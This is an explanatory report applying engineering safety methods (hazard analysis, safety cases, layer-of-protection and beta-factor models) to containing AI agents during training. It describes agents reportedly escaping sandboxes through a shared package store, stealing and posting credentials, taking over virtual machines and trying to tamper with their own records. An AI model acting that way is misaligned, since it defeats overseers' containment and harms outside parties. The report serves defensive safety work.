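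Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these hazards occur at a real company. They also accept that other analysts could draw the system differently and find other hazards. Their main result is therefore a list of things for developers to check. It was a good list, because slow decisions after an alert were part of what went wrong at OpenAI in June 2026, the month the study appeared.

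### Safety cases

After a hazard analysis lists the dangers, somebody must still decide whether the system may run. In several industries, the operator must first make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers likewise explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk.

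A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the test environment, the main claim might be that a particular model can train there for two weeks at an acceptable risk of escape. The supporting claims could be:

- No container or shared service has a path to the internet. The evidence is a check of the settings and the failure of equally capable models to find a path.
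- If an agent does find one, staff will know within 30 minutes. The evidence is a series of staged break-outs that the monitor caught.
- The engineer on duty will then stop the run. The evidence is unannounced drills.

A critic can now raise specific objections, such as that the drills may all have taken place on weekday afternoons, or that an engineer may have changed the store since the check. But if the hazard analysis overlooked the store, the argument could be coherent and still wrong. Mylius therefore holds that a safety case cannot give high assurance unless a systematic search for hazards comes first. He also cites Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to reach high assurance because the necessary security is so hard to achieve.

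OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The documents would not have to amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor.

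The guidelines fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary in Chinese by 卜, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and each of the senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

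OpenAI has since invited some outside checks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a four-month assessment by Apollo Research. The assessment divides the worry that models might secretly work against their developers into four claims, each of which could turn out to be false. One is that training did not reward such behaviour. The assessment is meant to complement OpenAI's own safety cases.

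OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Any safety case that relied on those systems being sound would have needed to be re-examined.

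### When the system searches for what the analysts missed

An AI agent, unlike a corroded pipe, might look for the deviation that the HAZOP team missed. Suppose the test environment has 20 possible routes out, and analysts find and close 19. That would remove 95% of the risk from a random fault that was equally likely on every route. But an agent that keeps trying routes until one works may eventually find the twentieth, so closing the other 19 may only have delayed its escape.

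Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that HAZOP assumes a process with a clear intent and no adversary. They add that FRAM assumes people and machines are working as well as they can in imperfect conditions, and would not suit an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi worries about "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines, apparently meaning listing risks and treating the list as complete. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That would help hazard analysts, since a blocked attempt may reveal a route missing from their list.

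Security engineers have long dealt with intelligent opponents. They draw attack trees, which are fault trees with an attacker's goal at the top, and assume that the attacker will choose the easiest branch. They prefer to list what a system may do and block everything else, so that a route nobody thought of is closed by default. They also hire people to attack the system and search for routes that a real attacker might find.

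OpenAI now follows its own advice by having teams of its strongest models attack its boundaries continuously, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's guidelines call for such attacks on every service a model could reach during training, which would include a package store. This answers the objection better than a longer list would, but only partly, because METR and Redwood made discoveries that OpenAI's own search had missed.

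In Leveson's approach, analysts do not need to list every cause if they can state the condition that must always hold. For example, the condition "No run may continue while its agent can reach an outside machine" covers a wrong setting, a known flaw and a flaw that nobody has discovered. Barrett and colleagues note that the method works for security as well as safety. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access likewise avoids the need to predict what an agent would do with a connection.

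The engineer still has to know whether the condition holds. If an agent can alter the logs, the engineer may believe that a run is contained when it is not, and so never order it stopped. The constraint identifies what analysts need to protect, including the information that reaches the engineer, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed.

The objection is therefore strongest for unknown software flaws, such as those in OpenAI's store, and much weaker for open connections, shared credentials and slow decisions, which are ordinary faults that these methods are good at finding.

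Barrett and colleagues leave open whether STPA would work at all for much more capable systems, and they know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. They still see a use for STPA there, because if designers cannot draw any control structure that would contain a planned system, they have learned that they should not build it.

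## Barriers, independence and common-cause failure

A hazard analysis can show a developer where it needs barriers, but the developer also has to judge how much protection those barriers give together. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten might all fail together only one time in a thousand, or almost one time in ten if they share causes of failure.

### Five levels of defence

Defence in depth means protecting people with successive layers, each of which should still work if the one before it fails. According to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud's *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017), the concept entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s. Early versions had three levels. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the five levels the industry settled on after studying severe accidents,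 including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems and monitoring |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management |
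| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

Good steel and regular inspection make a leak unlikely in a pipe that carries cooling water to a nuclear reactor. If a small leak starts, instruments detect the falling pressure and the control system corrects it. If the pipe breaks, emergency pumps send water to the core. If the pumps fail too, operators improvise, perhaps with any fresh water they can find. If radioactive material still gets out, the authorities tell people to shelter or leave.

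Levels 4 and 5 assume that the earlier levels have failed. Designers plan for both even though they expect the first three to hold. The IAEA considers it inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss emergency plans because a plant is well protected. Operators also may not use accident management to excuse faults in the earlier levels, or keep running a plant with one level missing because the others are in place. The frameworks that AI developers publish mostly cover the equivalent of levels 1 to 3.

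The levels must also be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Independence makes reliability much easier to check. To show with 95% confidence that a single barrier fails no more than one time in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. To show that a barrier fails no more than one time in ten, they need about 30. Three such barriers therefore take about 90 tests, but their combined failure rate is one in a thousand only if they fail independently.

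### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate whether a plant has enough barriers. AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* describes it as a simplified method that works with orders of magnitude and takes one pair of cause and consequence at a time. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens in a year and multiplies this by the probability that each barrier fails when called on. If something challenges the barriers ten times a year and three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, the result is:

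*10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 releases a year*

This is one release a century on average. The company adds barriers if that is more risk than it is willing to tolerate.

A barrier counts only if it is independent, meaning that it shares no components with the initiating event or with any other barrier in the calculation. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) warns of barriers that are "almost" independent, with separate equipment but the same supply of electricity, compressed air or cooling water. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also requires that a barrier be auditable, secure against unauthorised access and protected from careless changes. The consultancy Primatech points out that the same safeguard can be independent for one accident but not for another.

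The test works on the simplified test environment from the hazard analysis. Suppose that ten times a year an agent takes control of the package store and tries to attack an outside computer through it. The developer lists five barriers:

| Barrier | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The store's own permission checks | No, because the agent already controls the store |
| An alert generated from the store's logs | No, because the agent may be able to alter the logs |
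| A firewall that the store cannot reconfigure | Yes |
| An alert from a separate network monitor, on which the on-call engineer acts | Yes |
| An alert from a second monitor to the same engineer | No, because it depends on the same person |

If all five barriers were independent and each failed one time in ten, the developer could expect one release in 10,000 years. Counting only the two barriers that pass the test, it could expect one release every ten years.

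Professional analysts often get independence wrong. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted to the British safety regulator. Many failed to show that their barriers were independent. Often the same level gauge or controller appeared to serve more than one barrier. One company treated a failed gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted an alarm that relied on that gauge as protection. Operators also commonly had to respond to alarms while doing other work. Developers will probably find independence harder to establish in software that changes every week than in fuel depots, which change slowly and have parts that an inspector can walk up to.

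The strict rule gives no credit to a barrier that is only partly independent. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this rule pessimistic and the assumption of full independence too optimistic.

### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several barriers at once. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guidance on modelling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides each barrier's failures into those with their own cause and those with a shared cause. Beta (*β*) is the fraction of failures with a shared cause.

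Suppose again that each barrier fails with probability *p* = 0.1 when challenged, and that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, so *β* = 0.1.

1. The shared cause strikes with probability *βp* = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and all three barriers fail together.
2. Each barrier fails for its own reasons with probability *(1 − β)p* = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
3. All three fail for their own reasons with probability 0.09³, or about 0.0007.
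4. The probability of a release per challenge is therefore about 0.0107, ignoring a tiny overlap between the two cases:

*P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³*

With ten challenges a year, this gives about 0.11 releases a year, or one every nine years instead of one a century. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. The version in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of the documentation for an engineering program, leaves out the separate failures and would give 0.10 releases a year here.

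| Arrangement, with ten challenges a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|
| Three barriers, no shared cause | 0.01 |
| Three barriers, 1% of failures shared | 0.02 |
| Three barriers, 10% shared | 0.11 |
| Four barriers, 10% shared | 0.10 |
| Three barriers, all failures shared | 1 |

A fourth barrier would cut the risk by 90% if no failures had a shared cause, but here the reduction is only about 6%. The developer would do far better to find out what its three existing barriers have in common.

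The model rests on several assumptions:

- The shared cause disables every barrier. In practice it might disable two out of three, and more detailed models estimate how often that happens.
- The barriers are alike, with the same *p* and the same *β*.
- *β* stays the same when the barriers improve. The model therefore predicts that halving each barrier's failure rate also halves the number of common-cause failures, which is often false.
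- Challenges do not affect one another, and every barrier is back in working order before the next one.
- Somebody can estimate *β*. Nuclear engineers have decades of failure records to draw on, and the industrial standard IEC 61508 includes a method for electronic equipment. AI developers have very few records of this kind.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found from experience that an increased potential for common-cause failure often makes a fault substantially more serious. For AI containment, a *β* of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real value could be much higher.

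### The loss of power at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from Japan's power grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out all but one of the emergency generators, along with switchboards and some of the backup batteries. Without power, operators could not keep the cores cool, and three reactors melted down.

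The plant had spare generators for every reactor. If each of two generators fails to start one time in a hundred, both will fail together one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. The failures aren't independent when the same water can reach both generators, and good maintenance doesn't protect a generator from flooding.

The generator that survived served reactor 6. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground. Two other air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but they could not supply power because the switchboards they fed were under water. An analyst who looked only at the generators would have counted them as independent.

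Fifteen years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA had warned that a flood could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it, so the theory had not overlooked this kind of failure. The mistake lay largely in the design basis, because the plant's owner had planned for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that came. Veneau and colleagues conclude that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth.

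The IAEA recommends different remedies for different shared causes of failure. Distance and walls protect duplicate equipment against fire and flood, but not against a design error that every copy contains. Against such errors, engineers use diversity, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way.

### A shared store and a shared credential

OpenAI's package store was a common cause of the same sort, because three barriers depended on it. The shared credential defeated the separation between test runs, the store's own route to the internet defeated the block on direct internet access, and a flaw in the store's permission checks defeated the limits on each agent's permissions. More containers of the same design would not have helped, because each would have connected to the same store.

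Detection failed differently. A separate monitoring tool raised the alert of 27 June. Agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own work, but OpenAI observed no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read. Detection failed later, when staff decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and mitigate attacks. Its new design isolates the network around each sandbox and again around the larger cluster of computers, and aims to stop any run or service from changing its own network boundary.

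The two network layers pass the chemical engineers' test for independence only if they share nothing that an agent could take over. A single administrator account with control over both layers would make them dependent. So would using the same firewall software in both, since the two copies would have the same flaws.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers also speak of defence in depth when they combine several methods of training a model to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, published in October of that year, asked whether those methods share weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

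- Developers find it too costly to use.
- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

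They then reasoned through all 49 combinations, using published research where it existed.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, following written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
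| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models and uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

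Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap to add to today's training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Six of the seven techniques may fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering complement each other best because they share only that weakness, but nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but both would be expensive.

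Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose a developer's existing technique fails in 10% of cases. Adding a second technique that fails in only 5% of cases, all within that same 10%, would leave 5% of cases unprotected. Adding one that fails in 30% of cases, but independently of the first, would leave only 3% unprotected.

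These results are tentative, since Dung and Mai ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory. Their table shows whether a weakness applies but not how likely it is to matter, so it can't be used to calculate *β*. Two techniques may also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. Some entries are debatable even on the paper's own reasoning. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both.

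Dung and Mai's paper covers training techniques but not monitoring, testing or containment. Dung and Mai see these other measures as promising additions because they work so differently from training. For example, a locked-down network does not depend on the model being honest. The two kinds of protection can still share a cause of failure, since a jump in capability could defeat both the training and the sandbox.

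### Why agents strain the arithmetic

Ten challenges a year may be reasonable for a storage tank, but an AI developer can start 100,000 runs in a short time. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release, and the runs are independent, the developer should expect about ten releases. The probability of at least one is:

*1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.99995*

To keep the probability of any release at about 1%, the developer would need to reduce the chance per run to 1 in 10 million.

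The calculation treats runs as independent, which is not quite true of software. A permission check fails only if it has a flaw, and then it fails every time someone uses that flaw. If "1 in 10,000" is the probability that any usable flaw exists, the chance of a release is still only 1 in 10,000 after 100,000 runs, though a flaw that does exist could cause many releases. Real test environments probably fall between these extremes, because tasks differ from run to run and engineers keep changing the settings.

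Agents also look for the weakest path. Suppose a test environment has ten routes out. Nine have three independent barriers, one has a single barrier, and each barrier fails one time in ten. A random fault that strikes one of the routes has about a 1% chance of causing a release. An agent that tries all ten has about an 11% chance of getting out, and nearly all of that risk comes from the single-barrier route. Layer of protection analysis can miss this because it considers one cause at a time.

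A barrier's chance of failure also varies with conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the July message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. The agents rarely gave up. A barrier's failure rate in short, easy tests may therefore be a poor guide to its failure rate in long, difficult ones.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate barriers is most misleading when agents share discoveries. Suppose an agent must pass three barriers in sequence and has a one in ten chance of defeating each. If every agent has to start from the beginning, one in a thousand gets through, so a release takes 1,000 attempts on average. Now suppose each agent attacks one barrier, and a defeated barrier stays open for later agents because nobody restores it. Each barrier still takes ten attempts on average, so a release takes only 30.

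OpenAI argues that independent controls force a group of agents to get past all of them at once. Its own incident shows that this holds only if the agents cannot save their progress. In that incident, agents left stolen credentials and working methods where later agents could find them, and the group got through one defence at a time over several days.

Copies of one model are also a source of common-cause failure, because they have the same skills and tend to try the same things. On 9 July two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes within hours of each other, and OpenAI says the second did so independently. A method that works for one copy will probably occur to others, even if the developer has cut off all communication between them.

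Nuclear security specialists, who plan for intruders rather than equipment failures, face a similar problem. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that the successive barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and depend on somebody to respond. If the guards do not come, a second fence delays the intruder only a little longer. Several alarms in an AI laboratory may likewise depend on one on-call engineer.

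### What engineers can still use

Testing barriers for independence is useful even when nobody can quantify their reliability. A developer can check each pair of barriers for a credential, service, administrator or staff member that both depend on. This takes little time and would have drawn attention to OpenAI's package store.

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates still gives a useful best case, because barriers that share causes fail together more often than this figure predicts. If even the best case is unacceptable, the developer need not calculate any further. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would let through about 100 of 100,000 serious attempts. If that is too many, the developer would have to reduce the number of attempts by ending runs in which the agent is stuck, or remove the route by disconnecting a service.

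The beta-factor model can show how sensitive a result is to shared causes. A developer that does not know *β* can try 1%, 10% and 50%. If the result is acceptable only at 1%, safety depends on the barriers being almost independent, and the developer needs good evidence that they are. Chambers and colleagues found that only one of the analyses they assessed had included any sensitivity check.

Engineers can also restore some of the independence that agents take away. If they wipe shared services between runs and issue new credentials for each run, an agent cannot build on what earlier ones did. In the example with three barriers, a complete reset after every run raises the average number of attempts from 30 back to 1,000.

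Some shared parts are unavoidable. A reactor has one pressure vessel, and no independent level of defence can deal with its sudden rupture. For such parts, the IAEA calls for precautions on the part itself, such as better materials, wider safety margins and regular inspection. An AI developer could treat the system that stops its runs in the same way, by testing it often and pausing all runs whenever it is out of order.

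## How other industries build for a release

Engineers in several industries expect some hazardous material to get past their barriers, and they design for it. A reactor's containment building is allowed to leak, up to a limit. High-containment laboratories treat their exhaust air and wastewater. Aircraft designers assume that an engine will one day throw metal through its casing. Accidents have tested all three kinds of design, with mixed results.

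### Reactors: a building with an allowed leak rate

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from uranium fuel inside a steel vessel. The fuel stays hot after shutdown because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks, the escaping water turns to steam, and the fuel may overheat and give off radioactive gas and dust. A thick concrete or steel shell, called the containment building, encloses all of this.

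Designers of a nuclear reactor's containment building start with an accident, usually the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and calculate the peak pressure inside the building. For one American plant, a document held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a peak of 47 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, at 271 °F (133 °C). A building with doors, cables and many pipes through its walls can't be perfectly tight at that pressure, so each plant has an allowed leak rate. At this plant, the limit is 0.1% of the weight of the air and steam inside per day.

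The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) requires three kinds of leak test:

- **Type A** measures the whole building. Staff pump it full of air and work out how much escapes.
- **Type B** measures doors, seals and the places where cables and pipes pass through the wall.
- **Type C** measures the valves that must close off pipes in an accident.

The whole-building test has to detect very small changes in pressure. At 47 psi above atmospheric pressure, the absolute pressure is about 62 psi, and a leak of 0.1% a day lowers it by only 0.06 psi in a day. Cooling the air by 0.3 °C would lower the pressure by about as much, even with no leak. The air therefore has to settle for about four hours before the test starts. Staff then check the result with a second test, usually by opening a small leak of known size to see whether their instruments register it. The two results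 must agree to within a quarter of the allowed leak rate.

To pass, a building must leak at less than 75% of the allowed rate. To keep staff from making the result look better than it should, the rules forbid repairs and adjustments between the pre-test inspection and the test. Valves must close by their normal mechanism, and nobody may tighten them afterwards. After a major modification, the affected part needs a new test.

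The NRC offers plants two schedules for leak-testing containment buildings. The stricter one requires three whole-building tests every ten years and an air lock test every six months. If a building fails two whole-building tests in a row, it must be tested at every refuelling or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until it passes two in a row. The other schedule depends on a plant's record. Under a guideline from NEI, the American nuclear industry's association, it allows up to 15 years between whole-building tests. An interval that long may suit concrete, which changes slowly, but it would be a poor model for software.

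If an accident could push the pressure above what a reactor's containment building can withstand, operators can open a filtered vent, which lets gas out through water, sand or metal fibre. The filter catches most of the radioactive dust and much of the iodine, but not gases such as xenon. The operators accept this small release to prevent the building from bursting and releasing much more. Sweden fitted filtered vents to all its reactors in the 1980s. After Fukushima, the NRC required stronger vents on some older American reactors, but not filters.

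A core catcher is a heat-resistant basin or floor that holds fuel that has melted through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The molten fuel spreads out there so that water can cool it before it melts through the building's foundations. Several newer reactor designs have one, including the European Pressurised Reactor.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The containment building at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, withstood an accident on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to shut off the leak, and about half the core melted. That afternoon hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building, but the pressure stayed below the design limit.

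Some radioactive gas escaped anyway, mainly because ordinary pipes carried reactor water through the wall to an auxiliary building that had no such protection. Investigators estimated that about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped.

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test blew apart a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Strong compartments surrounded some of the reactor's pipes, but there was no containment building over the core, and the explosion exposed it to the open air. The fire and the release lasted about ten days while helicopter crews dropped sand, lead and boron onto the wreck. Later estimates put the iodine release at nearly 50 million curies, roughly three million times as much as at Three Mile Island.

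The containment building explains only part of the difference between the releases at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Water trapped much of the iodine at Three Mile Island, and the reactor there did not explode. A building designed to withstand a broken pipe might not have survived the explosion at Chernobyl.

The closest AI equivalent of a containment building is the network boundary around a whole research cluster, which encloses all the sandboxes. The pipes at Three Mile Island resemble OpenAI's package store because both were openings that people needed for normal work.

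The allowed leak rate also has a counterpart in AI security. If a developer limits outgoing traffic so that no more than 0.1% of a weights file can leave in a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy the whole file. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 to make its weights harder to steal. Lampson's 1973 suggestion to accept a leak but cap its rate works on the same principle.

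The comparison doesn't hold for an agent's effects. Radiation doses grow with the amount of material released, so a small leak does little harm, but an agent's most damaging output may be tiny. The 14 credentials that agents posted to their message board before the attack on Hugging Face would fit in a short email, so no practical limit on traffic would have blocked them.

### Laboratories: controlling what flows out

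The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard American manual on laboratory safety. It defines four biosafety levels, according to the organism and the work:

- **Level 1** is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. An ordinary bench and a sink are enough.
- **Level 2** is for moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella*. Staff restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for work that may create splashes or droplets.
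- **Level 3** is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The laboratory needs two sets of doors and inward airflow.
- **Level 4** is for exotic and often fatal agents such as the Ebola virus. Staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply.

Fans extract slightly more air from the laboratory than they supply, which keeps its pressure below that of the corridor. If a door seal leaks, air flows in instead of out. Staff must verify that the flow does not reverse when a fan fails. At biosafety level 4, exhaust air passes through filters that stop at least 99.97% of particles of a size that is especially hard to catch, and heat or chemicals kill anything alive in the waste water.

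An AI developer can do something similar by loading software libraries into a test environment and letting nothing out. This only works for material chosen in advance. An agent that browses the web has to send requests, and each request can carry information out.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped by a route that inward airflow does not block. The disease spreads fast among cattle, pigs and sheep but rarely affects people. A government research institute and two companies, Merial and Stabilitech, all worked with the same laboratory strain of the virus at Pirbright, in southern England. The strain was in category 4, the highest in the British classification for animal diseases, according to *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* (Raleigh, 2007).

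The release was discovered only when animals on a nearby farm fell ill at the start of August. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and said that live virus could enter the site's drains and had probably leaked from them into the soil (statement in Vetclick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak*, 2007). The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* describes pipes pierced by tree roots and poorly sealed manhole covers. After heavy rain, contaminated water probably reached the surface. HSE also criticised poor control of people and vehicles (quoted in The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source*, 2007), and vehicles probably carried the virus off the site. The authorities killed hundreds of animals and restricted the movement of livestock.

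Merial treated its waste once, then sent it through the drains to the institute for final treatment. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that Merial had met its obligations for the first treatment, though HSE thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's facilities. The drains were therefore part of the containment, but their condition suggests that people had regarded them as ordinary plumbing. An independent reviewer, Brian Spratt, called the site's inspection and record-keeping "complacent".

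The open connection at Irregular similarly arose between two organisations that shared responsibility for containment. A developer that uses outside testers could assign a named owner to each of its connections with them, as a site could for its drains.

The cases differ in the evidence investigators had. HSE could not be certain which laboratory was responsible, because all three had used the same strain. Agents usually leave logs, which OpenAI used to trace its agents' actions in detail once it knew to look.

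### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which the company loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The policy borrowed the idea that precautions should become stricter as the hazard grows, and that a developer should have them ready before taking on the greater hazard. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously. The company had not yet defined level 4.

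Anthropic changed its AI safety levels as it used them. In 2024 it redefined a level as a set of safeguards instead of a class of model. In May 2025 it applied the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By 2026 its policy tied precautions to particular capabilities.

The scheme was hard to transfer partly because a laboratory director normally knows which organism is arriving and can look up the precautions. An AI developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it, and by then the hazard already exists. Level 3 also concentrated on theft of the weights and misuse by customers, whereas biosafety levels mainly address accidents during the work itself, which is when the failures of 2026 occurred.

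### Aircraft engines: designing for the failure nobody can contain

A jet engine contains rows of blades fixed to heavy spinning discs. Blades break fairly often, for example when a bird hits them. *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, section 33.94 of the aviation rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to run an engine at its maximum permitted speed and make its most critical blade fail. The engine must contain the damage without catching fire or breaking its mountings for at least 15 seconds, unless it shuts itself down first.

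A disc carries far more energy than a blade. Containing a burst disc is impractical in most large engines, according to *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, a Federal Aviation Administration review of one accident. Manufacturers instead have to make discs so robust that none should fail in the life of the fleet.

The FAA's advisory document AC 20-128A, *Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards Caused by Uncontained Turbine Engine* (1997), counts 676 cases between 1962 and 1989 in which parts of a rotor escaped from an engine, or about one for every 1.6 million hours of engine operation. In 93 cases the aircraft suffered significant damage but could land safely. Another 15 led to a crash landing, critical injuries, deaths or the loss of the aircraft.

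American rules therefore require protection both inside and outside the engine casing. The engine must contain a broken blade, and section 25.903(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024) requires "design precautions" to minimise the danger to the aircraft if a rotor fails. A related section exempts uncontained rotor failure from the usual limits on how likely a dangerous failure may be. The limit for a catastrophic failure is generally about one in a billion flight hours. The 15 worst cases amount to one in 73 million engine hours, so discs had failed far more often than that. Regulators accepted this and asked designers to limit the damage.

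The FAA's advice is to "assume a rotor failure will occur" and work out what the pieces would hit. It gives designers a set of standard fragments:

| Fragment | Spread on either side of the disc's plane | Goal for the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a disc | 3° | No more than 1 in 20 |
| A piece with a thirtieth of the mass of disc and blades | 5° | No more than 1 in 40 |
| Three thirds of a disc at once, in random directions, striking duplicated systems | 3° | No more than 1 in 10 |
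| Small pieces of blade | 15° | No figure, but designers must consider shielding |

Designers draw the possible paths of fragments on plans of the aircraft and try to keep critical parts out of them. In large aircraft, the cockpit should be outside the 15° zone unless it has a shield. If two control lines do the same job, they should be far enough apart that one fragment can't cut both. Fuel shutoff valves should be outside the danger zone, because closing them may be the only way to put out a fire. In their analysis, designers also allow at least 15 seconds before the crew begins to shut down the engine.

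These design goals, including the one chance in 20 of losing the aircraft, apply after containment has failed. They are in addition to efforts to prevent the burst. The FAA accepts that some aircraft may be unable to meet them, and it also weighs cost. In a 1995 Federal Register notice, it explained that it had never specifically required aircraft to have features that contain a rotor.

### United 232

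On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people aboard when the fan disc in its tail engine burst. The aircraft, a DC-10, used three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. The systems shared no fluid, and the pilots could still control the aircraft if any one of them failed. But the pipes ran close together in the tail because space was tight, and debris from the disc disabled all three systems.

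The crew heard a bang and soon saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The DC-10 had no manual backup, because its control surfaces were too heavy to move by hand. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger helped the pilots steer by changing the thrust of the two wing engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the burst. The right wing touched the ground first, and the aircraft rolled over and caught fire. The accident killed 111 people, and 185 survived. In later simulator trials, a safe landing proved virtually impossible.

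Prevention had already failed. A crack had grown from a flaw that was in the disc when it was made around 1971. Inspectors examined the disc six times, and at the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, they missed a crack about half an inch (12 mm) long. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named weaknesses in that inspection process as the probable cause.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (1990), the NTSB also criticised the aircraft's design, writing that the designers and the certification rules should have given more weight to debris striking the hydraulic systems. It saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more systems of the same kind, and recommended research into a backup with a different power source.

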